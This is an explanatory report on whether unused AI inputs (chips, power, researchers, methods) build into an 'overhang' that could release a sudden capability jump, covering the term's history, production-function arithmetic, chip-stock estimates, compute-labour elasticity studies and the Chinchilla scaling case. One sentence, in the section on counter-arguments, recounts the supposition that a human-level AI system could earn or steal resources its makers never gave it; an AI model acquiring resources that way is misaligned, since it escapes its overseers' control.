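# Input balancing in AI development: why unused capacity may not build up, and when it does

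## What is slack in AI inputs, and why would it matter?

Building an AI model takes several inputs: specialised chips, electricity to run them, buildings to hold and cool them, training data, researchers, and the methods those researchers develop (model designs and training procedures, which older writing on the subject usually calls "software"). Chips take the largest share of the money. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists. But chips are only useful in combination with the other inputs. They sit unused without power, and even at full load they produce a mediocre model if the training method is poor.

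Economists call inputs like these *complementary*, meaning that they are worth more together and are poor substitutes for one another. A delivery firm with ten vans and six drivers can send out only six vans each morning. Drivers are the *binding input*, the one whose shortage currently limits output. One more driver would put another van on the road, while an eleventh van would add no deliveries. The four parked vans are *slack*, the amount of an input above what the other inputs allow the firm to use. If the firm hired four more drivers, it could deliver two-thirds more parcels within a day, without buying a van.

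(One driver to one van is a simplification, of course. The firm could pay its six drivers overtime, and an AI developer who is short of one input can often stretch another to cover part of the gap. The worse the replacement works, the closer the case comes to the vans.)

The same idea appears in farming as Liebig's law of the minimum, which holds that the scarcest nutrient sets a crop's growth. A Stanford course applies the law to AI hardware with an online calculator, in which the whole supply grows only as fast as the slowest-growing of chips, memory, energy and networking. According to the course page, though, the real factors are not fully independent.

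The input that limits AI development can change from year to year, and the shortage can occur far up the supply chain from the AI developer. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and Epoch AI judges that this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. A memory shortage does not leave finished chips unused. If anything goes unused, it is probably something earlier in the supply chain that needed the memory. An electricity shortage, by contrast, can leave finished chips unused after someone has bought them.

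The worry about slack starts with cases where finished chips pile up because of some other constraint. If developers bought chips for two years faster than utilities could connect data centres to the grid, and a batch of connections then came through in one season, computing capacity ("compute") would jump by the whole backlog at once. Methods could also be what holds progress back. If a researcher then found a much better one, a developer could copy it onto every suitable machine it has, so the jump could come within weeks, and regulators, safety researchers and everyone else would have about that long to react.

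When power is the constraint, the slack is easy to see because machines sit switched off or still in their crates. When methods are the constraint, the chips are almost certainly busy, since few owners would leave a processor that costs as much as a car switched off while they wait for a better algorithm. They use it to run advertising models or second-rate experiments instead. Such chips are *redirectable capacity*, which is capacity already in use that could be put to a different use, and a count of idle machines would miss all of it.

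### Where the word "overhang" comes from

The idea existed before the word became popular. Between the mid-1980s and the end of the 1990s, several writers, including Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, used hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the common form of their argument: computers more powerful than a human brain will become cheap within a few decades, the software will probably follow within two decades after that, and so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060.

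If the software arrives late, hardware will have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, and there will be far more computing power than the first working program needs. Sandberg's blog summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that an early transition to advanced AI would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AIs much faster than humans by the time somebody designs the software. She added that people can copy software, which turns one working system into many.

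The term "hardware overhang" entered the wider debate through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked how fast an AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it, a transition he called the takeoff. He used "recalcitrance" for how strongly a system resists further improvement. A hardware overhang was one reason recalcitrance might be low, because a project with a newly human-level system could improve it a great deal by giving it more machines. He also described a content overhang, the mass of written human knowledge that such a system could quickly read.

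AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone has developed the software for them. Many such systems could then appear almost as soon as the first. If the software instead comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI will be very costly and rare for a while.

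After that, the term took on different meanings. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short forum post, advised people to avoid the term or define it on every use. Its author had asked some friends what it meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought that concept useless, for a reason that seems right. With good enough methods, very little hardware would be enough, so the claim is uninformative until someone specifies the methods. The post suggested a different standard definition, the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

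A commenter on the post said the term mixed two ideas, one that applies before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) and one that applies after. A pre-AGI overhang exists if somebody could find an algorithm that reaches AGI before training runs have grown to the largest attainable size. A post-AGI overhang is how much more intelligence a better design could get from the same compute as the first AGI. Bostrom discussed what happens after human-level AI, but much of the later debate is about the years before it, which explains a good part of the confusion.

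In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) returned to the AI Impacts definition of overhang as the one that matches the original use, and argued that if an approach like today's language models reaches AGI level, the hardware that trained the model could run something like millions of copies of it at once. By this definition, an overhang can exist even if no chip was ever idle.

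These definitions give different answers to whether there is an overhang now, so this report uses only one from here on. An *overhang* is a stock of some input, usually chips but possibly power or skilled staff, that is large enough to raise capability quickly once another constraint lifts. A few thousand unplugged chips are slack but not an overhang, because switching them on would change little. Chips that would still need two years of construction work after the power arrives are not yet an overhang either. Redirectable capacity can be part of an overhang even though it is not slack.

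### The counter-argument

Firms can see which input is holding them back, so they stop buying more of the others and spend the money on that one. By the time the constraint lifts, they have little unused capacity in the other inputs to draw on.

Readers of Bostrom raised an early version of this objection. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's session on his chapter about takeoff speed, one participant asked why a project with a new human-level AI would have been running on very little hardware. If hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly make up for mediocre software, the project should already be using a lot of it. Likewise, an AI that could learn from the whole internet would have read most of it while it was still less capable. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly argued that a system that showed any promise would probably be running near the limit of the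 hardware its owners could plausibly provide, and that believing in a hardware overhang means believing AI researchers would happily "leave money on the table".

Another member of the reading group tentatively defended Bostrom by suggesting that weaker systems might be unable to use the extra resources at all, just as an animal that cannot read gets nothing from a library, until at some point they suddenly gain the ability. The same commenter saw that this sudden ability would then need explaining, and that the overhang can't explain it. That objection is fair, but much of the worry remains, because an overhang can make the first step bigger without causing it. In the delivery firm example, adding four drivers is a minor change, but output rises by two-thirds because the vans are already there.

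The other defence was that a human-level system could earn or steal resources its makers never had. The commenter thought this might work for nine men in a basement but not for a project with a government's budget. By 2026 the leading developers are clearly closer to the government project. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so it already knows how useful hardware is.

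Even a perfect balance of inputs would not guarantee smooth progress. People who oppose slowing AI down sometimes argue that using the world's hardware steadily keeps change gradual because no backlog can form. The website If Anyone Builds It replies, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, that intelligence probably has threshold effects. It notes that the path from chimpanzee-level to human-level minds was gradual, yet the results at the two ends are wildly different. If that is right, capability could jump even with no slack in any input, because the balancing argument covers only jumps that come from releasing a stockpile.

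### How large the stock of chips is

Whether a given number of chips could matter depends on how many exist in total. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts other chips by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real workloads can run well below these peak speeds.

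In January 2026 the world total passed into general circulation as "more than 15 million" H100-equivalents, the figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is higher for the end of 2025 and also makes a rough allowance for chips that customers had bought but not yet installed:

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
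|---|---|
| Cumulative sales to the third quarter of 2025 | about 16 million |
| Cumulative sales to the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
| In operation at the end of 2025, if installation takes one quarter | about 16 million |
| In operation at the end of 2025, if installation takes two quarters | about 12 million |

The January figure probably left out some or all of the last quarter's sales. All of these figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and Epoch AI gives most of its chip estimates a 90% range that spans roughly a factor of two. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that one million could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of GPT-4's. The chips counted in the January figure would alone draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Servers, networking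 and cooling would roughly double that.

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. That is close to the average growth in total capacity since 2022, which was about 3.3-fold a year in another of its datasets. Growth has since eased a little. Epoch AI finds that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Extrapolating at that rate from the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by the third quarter of 2025 gives a little over 40 million a year later.

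Tripling in a year also means that about two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025, or some 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, had been sold within the past year. Growth this fast can create slack quickly, but it can also quickly shrink that slack as a share of the total. If developers bought the wrong thing for a whole year, the mistake would cover most of the chips in existence. If they then corrected it and the stock tripled again, the same surplus would be about two-ninths of the total a year later, even if none of those chips had been put to use.

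## Why would a firm stop buying an input that is not binding?

*Input balancing* means moving spending from inputs in surplus to the binding one. A firm that wants more output for its money has a reason to do this even if nobody there knows about overhangs. A small worked example shows why, and how large a jump the firm avoids.

### Chips and power in fixed proportions

Suppose that each unit of chips needs exactly one unit of power, and that neither is any use alone. Write C for chips, P for power and Y for output, which could be trained models or research results. Then

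Y = min(C, P)

so output equals the smaller of the two quantities, as with the vans and drivers. Economists call this a Leontief production function. Each input costs 1 per unit, and the firm has 100 to spend.

If the firm buys 80 chips and 20 units of power, output is 20 and 60 chips sit idle. If another 60 units of power then become available, output quadruples to 80 without any new chips. If the firm had instead bought 50 of each, output would have been 50 from the start, and extra power alone would have added nothing because there would have been no idle chips to run.

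The firm balances quantities, so it spends equally on chips and power only because their prices are equal in this example. If a chip cost 1.6 and a unit of power cost 0.4, the best plan would still be to buy 50 of each, but 80% of the money would go to chips. So the large share of spending that leading AI companies devote to chips is not in itself a sign of surplus chips.

An input's marginal value is the extra output from one more unit of it. At 80/20, the marginal value of power is 1 and the marginal value of chips is 0, so moving one unit of money from chips to power raises output by 1. The same is true of every move until the firm reaches 50/50, after 30 moves. One more move would lower output from 50 to 49.

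The zero is a case of a general result in constrained optimisation called *complementary slackness*. Write the problem as making Y as large as possible while Y ≤ C and Y ≤ P. Each of these limits has a shadow price, which is the extra output the firm would get if the limit were one unit looser. Call the two shadow prices λ(C) and λ(P). At the best achievable output,

λ(C) × (C − Y) = 0 and λ(P) × (P − Y) = 0

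For each input, either the unused amount or the shadow price is zero. With 60 chips unused, the shadow price of chips must be zero.

Now let the firm choose its purchases as well. At the best plan, the last unit of money spent on chips must bring as much extra output as the last unit spent on power, or the firm could gain by shifting some. Chips cost money, so their shadow price has to be above zero, and a positive shadow price means that no chips are unused. The same goes for power. A firm that pays for both inputs and spends its budget as well as it can holds no slack in either. (At 50/50 both shadow prices are one half, because another unit of budget, split evenly, adds half a unit of output.)

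Often a firm can't buy more power because the utility has none to offer this year. If power is limited to 20, the best plan is to buy 20 chips and save the money for the other 60, or spend it on something else that helps. This is the case in which the firm literally stops buying chips. If the power limit later rises to 80, output can still go from 20 to 80, but the firm first has to order 60 chips and wait for them. Balancing therefore delays the rise in output but doesn't change the level it eventually reaches.

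The argument assumes that firms balance their inputs as they go. If a surplus has already built up, rebalancing is one way to put it to use. Suppose a firm holds 80 chips and 20 units of power and receives a new budget of 60. It will sensibly spend the whole budget on power, and its output will quadruple.

### When one input can partly replace another

Fixed proportions are a fair description of chips and power, since a chip can only draw so much electricity. Other pairs are looser. A developer with too few researchers can run a wide automated search over model designs, and one with too little compute can plan its experiments more carefully. Economists usually describe the cases in between with the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) formula, which with equal weights on the two inputs is

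Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is roughly the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ falls towards zero and the formula approaches min(C, P). At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and output here is √(CP), which is the Cobb-Douglas case. At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

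If ρ = −0.2, σ is about 0.83. For the 80/20 split, 80^(−0.2) is 0.416 and 20^(−0.2) is 0.549. Their average is 0.483, and 0.483^(−5) gives an output of about 38. The 50/50 split still gives 50, so the imbalance reduces output by 24%, compared with 60% under fixed proportions. Raising power to 80 multiplies output by 2.1 rather than 4.

Weaker complementarity therefore shrinks both the penalty for imbalance and the jump that an imbalance could release. This is somewhat reassuring, because firms have the strongest incentive to balance their inputs when an imbalance would release the largest jump.

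The argument is weaker under this formula, though, because every chip adds something to output. At 80/20, one more chip adds about 0.2 to output and one more unit of power adds about 1.1, so the firm should stop buying chips only because the same money adds about five times as much output when spent on power. If it can't get more power, it may well keep buying chips, and strictly speaking it has no slack.

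When inputs can partly substitute for each other, small imbalances also reduce output less. With 60 chips and 40 units of power, output is 49, only 2% short of the best possible. With fixed proportions, the same split would leave it 20% short. A finance department could easily miss a 2% loss, or notice it and have higher priorities. The jump from adding power would also be small, since raising it from 40 to 60 would multiply output by about 1.2.

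When the inputs can partly replace each other, a balanced firm also gains from extra power. If the 50/50 firm receives an extra 60 units of power, its output rises by 46%, to about 73. The unbalanced firm's output rises by 110% with the same addition. Balancing cuts the gain by more than half, but eliminates it only when the inputs can't replace each other at all.

### How complementary are compute and research labour?

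Researchers have studied compute and research labour more than any other pair of inputs, because of a dispute over whether AI systems that do AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which they improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If compute and labour are strong complements, large numbers of automated researchers would soon run short of compute for their experiments. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour also determines how much an imbalance between them matters to a developer today.

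If compute stays fixed and labour grows without limit, the CES formula with equal weights lets progress speed up by a factor of at most 2 to the power −1/ρ, which is 32 for ρ = −0.2. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had earlier used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which puts ρ near −0.4 and the ceiling near 6. The formula is symmetric, so the same ceilings apply if labour stays fixed and compute grows without limit.

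Forethought thinks that ρ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because it considers the manufacturing estimates a poor guide. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while the dispute is about changes of many orders of magnitude. They also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. But Forethought got the range mostly by working backwards from a ceiling. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do (better ideas, smaller experiments, stopping failed runs early), it judged a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, then worked out the matching ρ. That judgement is an informed guess, and it won't persuade readers who find a ceiling of 6 believable.

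Forethought also considers the differences within its range unimportant until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because the formula implies that a 1,000-fold increase in labour speeds progress up about 10 times at ρ = −0.2 and about 32 times at ρ = 0.

Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be higher. Forethought borrows the economist Chad Jones's explanation that when a firm suddenly has far more of one input, it can't use it well at first but later finds ways of working that suit the new mix. If so, the same two inputs are close to perfect complements, like vans and drivers, over a month, but much easier to substitute for each other over several years. A jump from released slack happens over weeks or months, so the low short-run value of ρ is the right one for estimating its size.

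Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI firms themselves. Their method starts from a firm that chooses research compute K and human researchers H to get a given amount of research at the lowest cost. If the wage is w and the price of compute is r, the cheapest mix satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

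If wages double relative to the price of compute, and firms respond by doubling compute per researcher, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then re-estimated σ with one change, replacing the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which inputs are used in fixed proportions.

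Both results come from the same history. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and firms increased compute per researcher by even more than the price change, as buyers do with substitutes. But the price of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and firms kept buying them even as the wage share of spending fell, which is how buyers treat complements. The disagreement is about what researchers need from compute, so more price data would not settle it.

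The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm in every year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts include product and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but one check, which prices compute differently, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 indicates complements, though 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1.

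A more basic problem is that such estimates assume the balancing this argument is meant to establish, because the equation holds only if firms already choose the cheapest mix of inputs. If developers had bought too much compute for a few years, in a rush or by mistake, the regression would produce a high elasticity estimate.

Estimates based on spending shares have the same weakness. When a firm minimises its costs, an input's share of spending, as a fraction, equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending at a leading developer, so they estimate that 1% more compute gives about 0.67% more research effort. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we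 expect, how soon?*, guessed that the programme would be about five times faster with ten times the compute, which works out at a similar 0.70% per 1%. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that compute was far from being a surplus input for that team.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a firm does not minimise its costs, its spending shares show only what it believes each input is worth. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and would like developers to give teams random amounts of labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill similarly propose random compute budgets. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues also list an easier option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

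Cunningham and colleagues stress that the binding input can be any of several: human labour, data, or compute for training, for experiments or for running the models. They also offer a formula that treats compute and methods asymmetrically. As an extreme case, capability = min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both are 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing until T rises. Input balancing then applies to methods too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may be why there is no stock of brilliant algorithms waiting for bigger computers, since developers who are short of compute have no incentive to discover such algorithms and could not test them.

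In that formula, extra compute always adds capability. With algorithms (A) at 10, raising compute (T) from 10 to 40 takes capability from 100 to 400, so the firm has reason to keep buying chips. If someone then improves the algorithms from 10 to 40, capability rises to 1,600, even though none of the compute was slack beforehand. If compute and methods combine in anything like this way, firms could behave exactly as the balancing argument predicts and still leave room for a large jump in capability.

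*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the newest paper to use the elasticity. It models research as many complementary tasks, some share of which AI systems can do. Tadepalli notes that estimates for compute and labour run from fixed proportions to substitutes, and settles on 0.61 (the value in GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation) with a range from 0 to 0.83. The model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it does not cover experiments. But it shows that complementarity could end once AI systems can do a large enough share of the tasks. People and machines would then be interchangeable at the margin, and total research effort would be their sum.

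*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, cites Oberfield and Raval's aggregate US estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but cautions that it applies to traditional capital, not AI. The table applies the candidate values to the 80/20 example, again with equal weights but with labour instead of power as the scarce input.

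| Elasticity σ | Where the value comes from | Output at 80/20 | Jump when the scarce input reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting frontier experiments (estimate of −0.10) | 20 | 4.0 times |
| 0.61 | Tadepalli's baseline | 34 | 2.3 times |
| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 36 | 2.2 times |
| 0.83 | Low end of Forethought's range | 38 | 2.1 times |
| 1 | High end of Forethought's range | 40 | 2.0 times |
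| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting raw compute | 46 | 1.7 times |

For an imbalance of this size, the jump is a little over twofold at any elasticity of substitution between 0.61 and 1, so most of the dispute over the elasticity matters little. The jump is much larger only if the inputs are used in close to fixed proportions, which may be the better description over a few months.

### What the argument takes for granted

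It takes six assumptions to get from "more of this input would add nothing" to "the firm will hold little of it unused." If one of them fails, slack (or a redirectable stock that works like it) can build up even when the firm's managers make no mistakes by their own standards.

1. The firm knows the right proportions. The example handed it the formula. A real developer has to guess how much compute each researcher can use and how large the next training run should be. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes the returns to scaling as deeply uncertain and the costs as enormous, and expects this to hold investment back. Caution of that kind leads to too little compute more often than too much, but a confident firm can err the other way.

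2. It can adjust quickly. In the example the firm went from 80/20 to 50/50 at once. If power takes years to arrive and chips take months, the firm has to order each of them on a forecast, and a wrong forecast stays wrong for as long as the lead time lasts.

3. It gains nothing from holding a surplus. An unplugged chip produces nothing today, but it may be worth having if chips will be scarce when the power arrives. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that people at several leading developers worried that they had spent too little on compute, or had failed to secure the power, chips or data-centre leases they now needed. Managers with that worry may buy early on purpose. Only a few months before, according to Albergotti, the talk had been of a bubble and of spending that companies would regret.

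4. It can stop paying. The 100 in the example was uncommitted money. A developer that has signed a contract for several years of chip deliveries has made a sunk commitment, and the chips keep coming after their marginal value has fallen to zero.

5. The firm bought the input for AI development, and no better use is waiting for it. Redirectable capacity, such as chips that run an advertising system at a profit, has a positive marginal value, so the firm rightly goes on buying it.

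6. No outside decision creates or lifts the constraint. A firm can respond to a shortage by paying more for the scarce input, but it can't buy its way past a refusal. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A refusal of this kind can arrive after the chips are on order, and an authority that later reverses it can release everything that has piled up in the meantime on a single day.

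## Do AI developers in fact rebalance their spending?

If developers balance their inputs, they should spend more on whatever is holding them back and less on anything they have too much of. Evidence of the extra spending is easy to find, but it can be mistaken for evidence that developers also spend less on the inputs they have in excess.

Spending on the bottleneck can shrink the possible jump in output even as the number of unused chips grows. Suppose the firm with 80 chips and power for only 20 raises its power fivefold within a year, enough for 100 chips, but also buys chips until it has 200. Its idle chips increase from 60 to 100, but fall from three-quarters of its total to half. Supplying the missing power would therefore double output instead of quadrupling it.

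A cut can also be hard to see from outside. When budgets double every year, a firm may rebalance by increasing spending on the surplus input by less than it had planned, and few firms publish their plans.

### Model size and training text

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text.

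In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked that advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, they compared different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, and they fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

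L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are constants to estimate. For a fixed N × D, the loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss as much as training it on 1% more text. The firm with 50 chips and 50 units of power had reached the same kind of balance. All three methods implied that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion.

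Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the result at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 of the subjects. It also took less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size. The comparison rests on only two large runs, and Chinchilla's extra training text may have contained more of the test material. But the gain appeared across so many kinds of test that leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of it.

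So for about two years, several leading developers put too much of their compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a developer can usually train a model of this size only once, so it has to work out the proportions from smaller runs. In this case, the smaller runs had given the wrong proportions. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the error to the way the 2020 work counted parameters, which had a large effect because its models were so small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) identifies the length of the warm-up phase at the start of training as another cause. Firms that take their proportions from the same paper can all be wrong in the same direction.

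The correction was also fast. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on text from the same collection as Gopher's, and it needed a new training run but no new chips. Forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year early, although Gopher had already been ahead of the forecast for June 2022. This is probably the closest recorded case to a sudden release of an imbalance, and it produced a clearly better model, but not a transformative improvement.

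Developers then moved well past the new rule. The two oldest ratios in the table come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the rest come from an Epoch AI dataset. The ratios for the last two models count only active parameters, because each uses a small part of its network for any given token.

| Model | Date | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 1.1 |
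| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 |
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | 2.2 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 3.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 22 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 484 |

BLOOM and GLM-130B came out after the Chinchilla paper but with the old proportions, probably because their developers had planned the runs before they could read it. Within a year LLaMA-65B was close to the new ratio. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models used about 20 times as much text per active parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. (These are models whose parameters anyone can download. The leading closed developers mostly keep such figures private.)

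This second departure from the rule was deliberate. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of answering users afterwards. Once developers counted that cost, the best proportions changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers overtrain a small model because it is cheaper to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that overtraining has a further benefit when the model attempts each question many times.

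Developers therefore made both changes that the balancing argument predicts, putting more compute into training text and less into model size. But the cut in size was automatic, because on a fixed compute budget, training on more tokens requires a smaller model. Nobody had to cancel a hardware order or leave machines unused.

### Researchers

In June 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind in AI, began hiring for a new "superintelligence" team. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that its leader would be Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had brought in through a deal worth almost $15 billion with his company, Scale AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), offers to researchers could top $100 million in the first year, and WIRED had reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, put the typical offer to the team's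 recruits at $200 million over four years, about 100 times what their peers earned.

Meta disputes these figures. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a spokesperson called the reports of $300 million packages false, and the company's chief technology officer said that only a small number of leadership roles command a premium. The exact amounts are uncertain, but market pay clearly rose, because OpenAI raised its own pay in response.

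Mark Zuckerberg attributed the hires to compute. Outlook Business' *Zuckerberg Says Autonomy & Access to Compute Power, Not Pay* reports him as saying that recruits value having more GPUs (AI chips) per researcher because it lets them experiment at scale. He had an interest in playing down the money, but his claim fits how a firm would act if researchers and compute were complementary inputs. Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. On a budget of that size, a researcher who makes the compute 0.3% more productive is worth over $50 million a year, roughly the yearly value of the offers that SemiAnalysis described.

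But while Meta was hiring, it was also putting up multi-billion-dollar GPU clusters in tents, SemiAnalysis reported. A firm with too many chips for its researchers would hire people and slow its chip orders. Meta was instead hurrying to get more chips running, so it did not treat chips as the surplus.

The hiring also did little to ease the shortage across the industry. Experienced researchers take years to train, so over a few months a company can gain them mainly by hiring them from another. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes rivals poaching from Meta and from each other until pay reached unprecedented levels. Much of the extra money raised researchers' pay without adding many researchers. Higher spending does more to increase the supply of power and chips, though with a delay.

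Developers can also get more work from scarce researchers by giving them AI tools. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, has recently been doubling about every month when valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Because these agents run on compute, a firm that is short of researchers still has a reason to buy chips.

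Company accounts can't yet show whether developers are shifting spending between staff and compute. That would take several years of figures, and Epoch AI has spending breakdowns for only three developers, each covering a year or less. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and $2.9 billion on staff and all other non-compute costs combined. Among Chinese developers, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research and development compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much.

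### Expert-made data and training environments

When Chinchilla was trained, the main training data was text from the web. Since OpenAI released o1, a model it trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, developers have also needed large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts. Most tasks come with an *environment*, the software the model works in. For example, the environment might be an imitation of Excel, and the task might be to build a table of revenue by region.

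Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy these products. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same work to other developers.

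Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a model uses about $2,400 of compute on each task during training. Saving $1,000 on a task is therefore a poor bargain if the task wastes that compute, as a bad task easily can. If the model fails on every attempt, or succeeds on every one, the scores don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones, and the model learns nothing even though the chips are running at full load.

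Spending on environments has risen quickly, though the best-known figure probably overstates it. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments. It projects that Anthropic's total will grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be well short of $1 billion.

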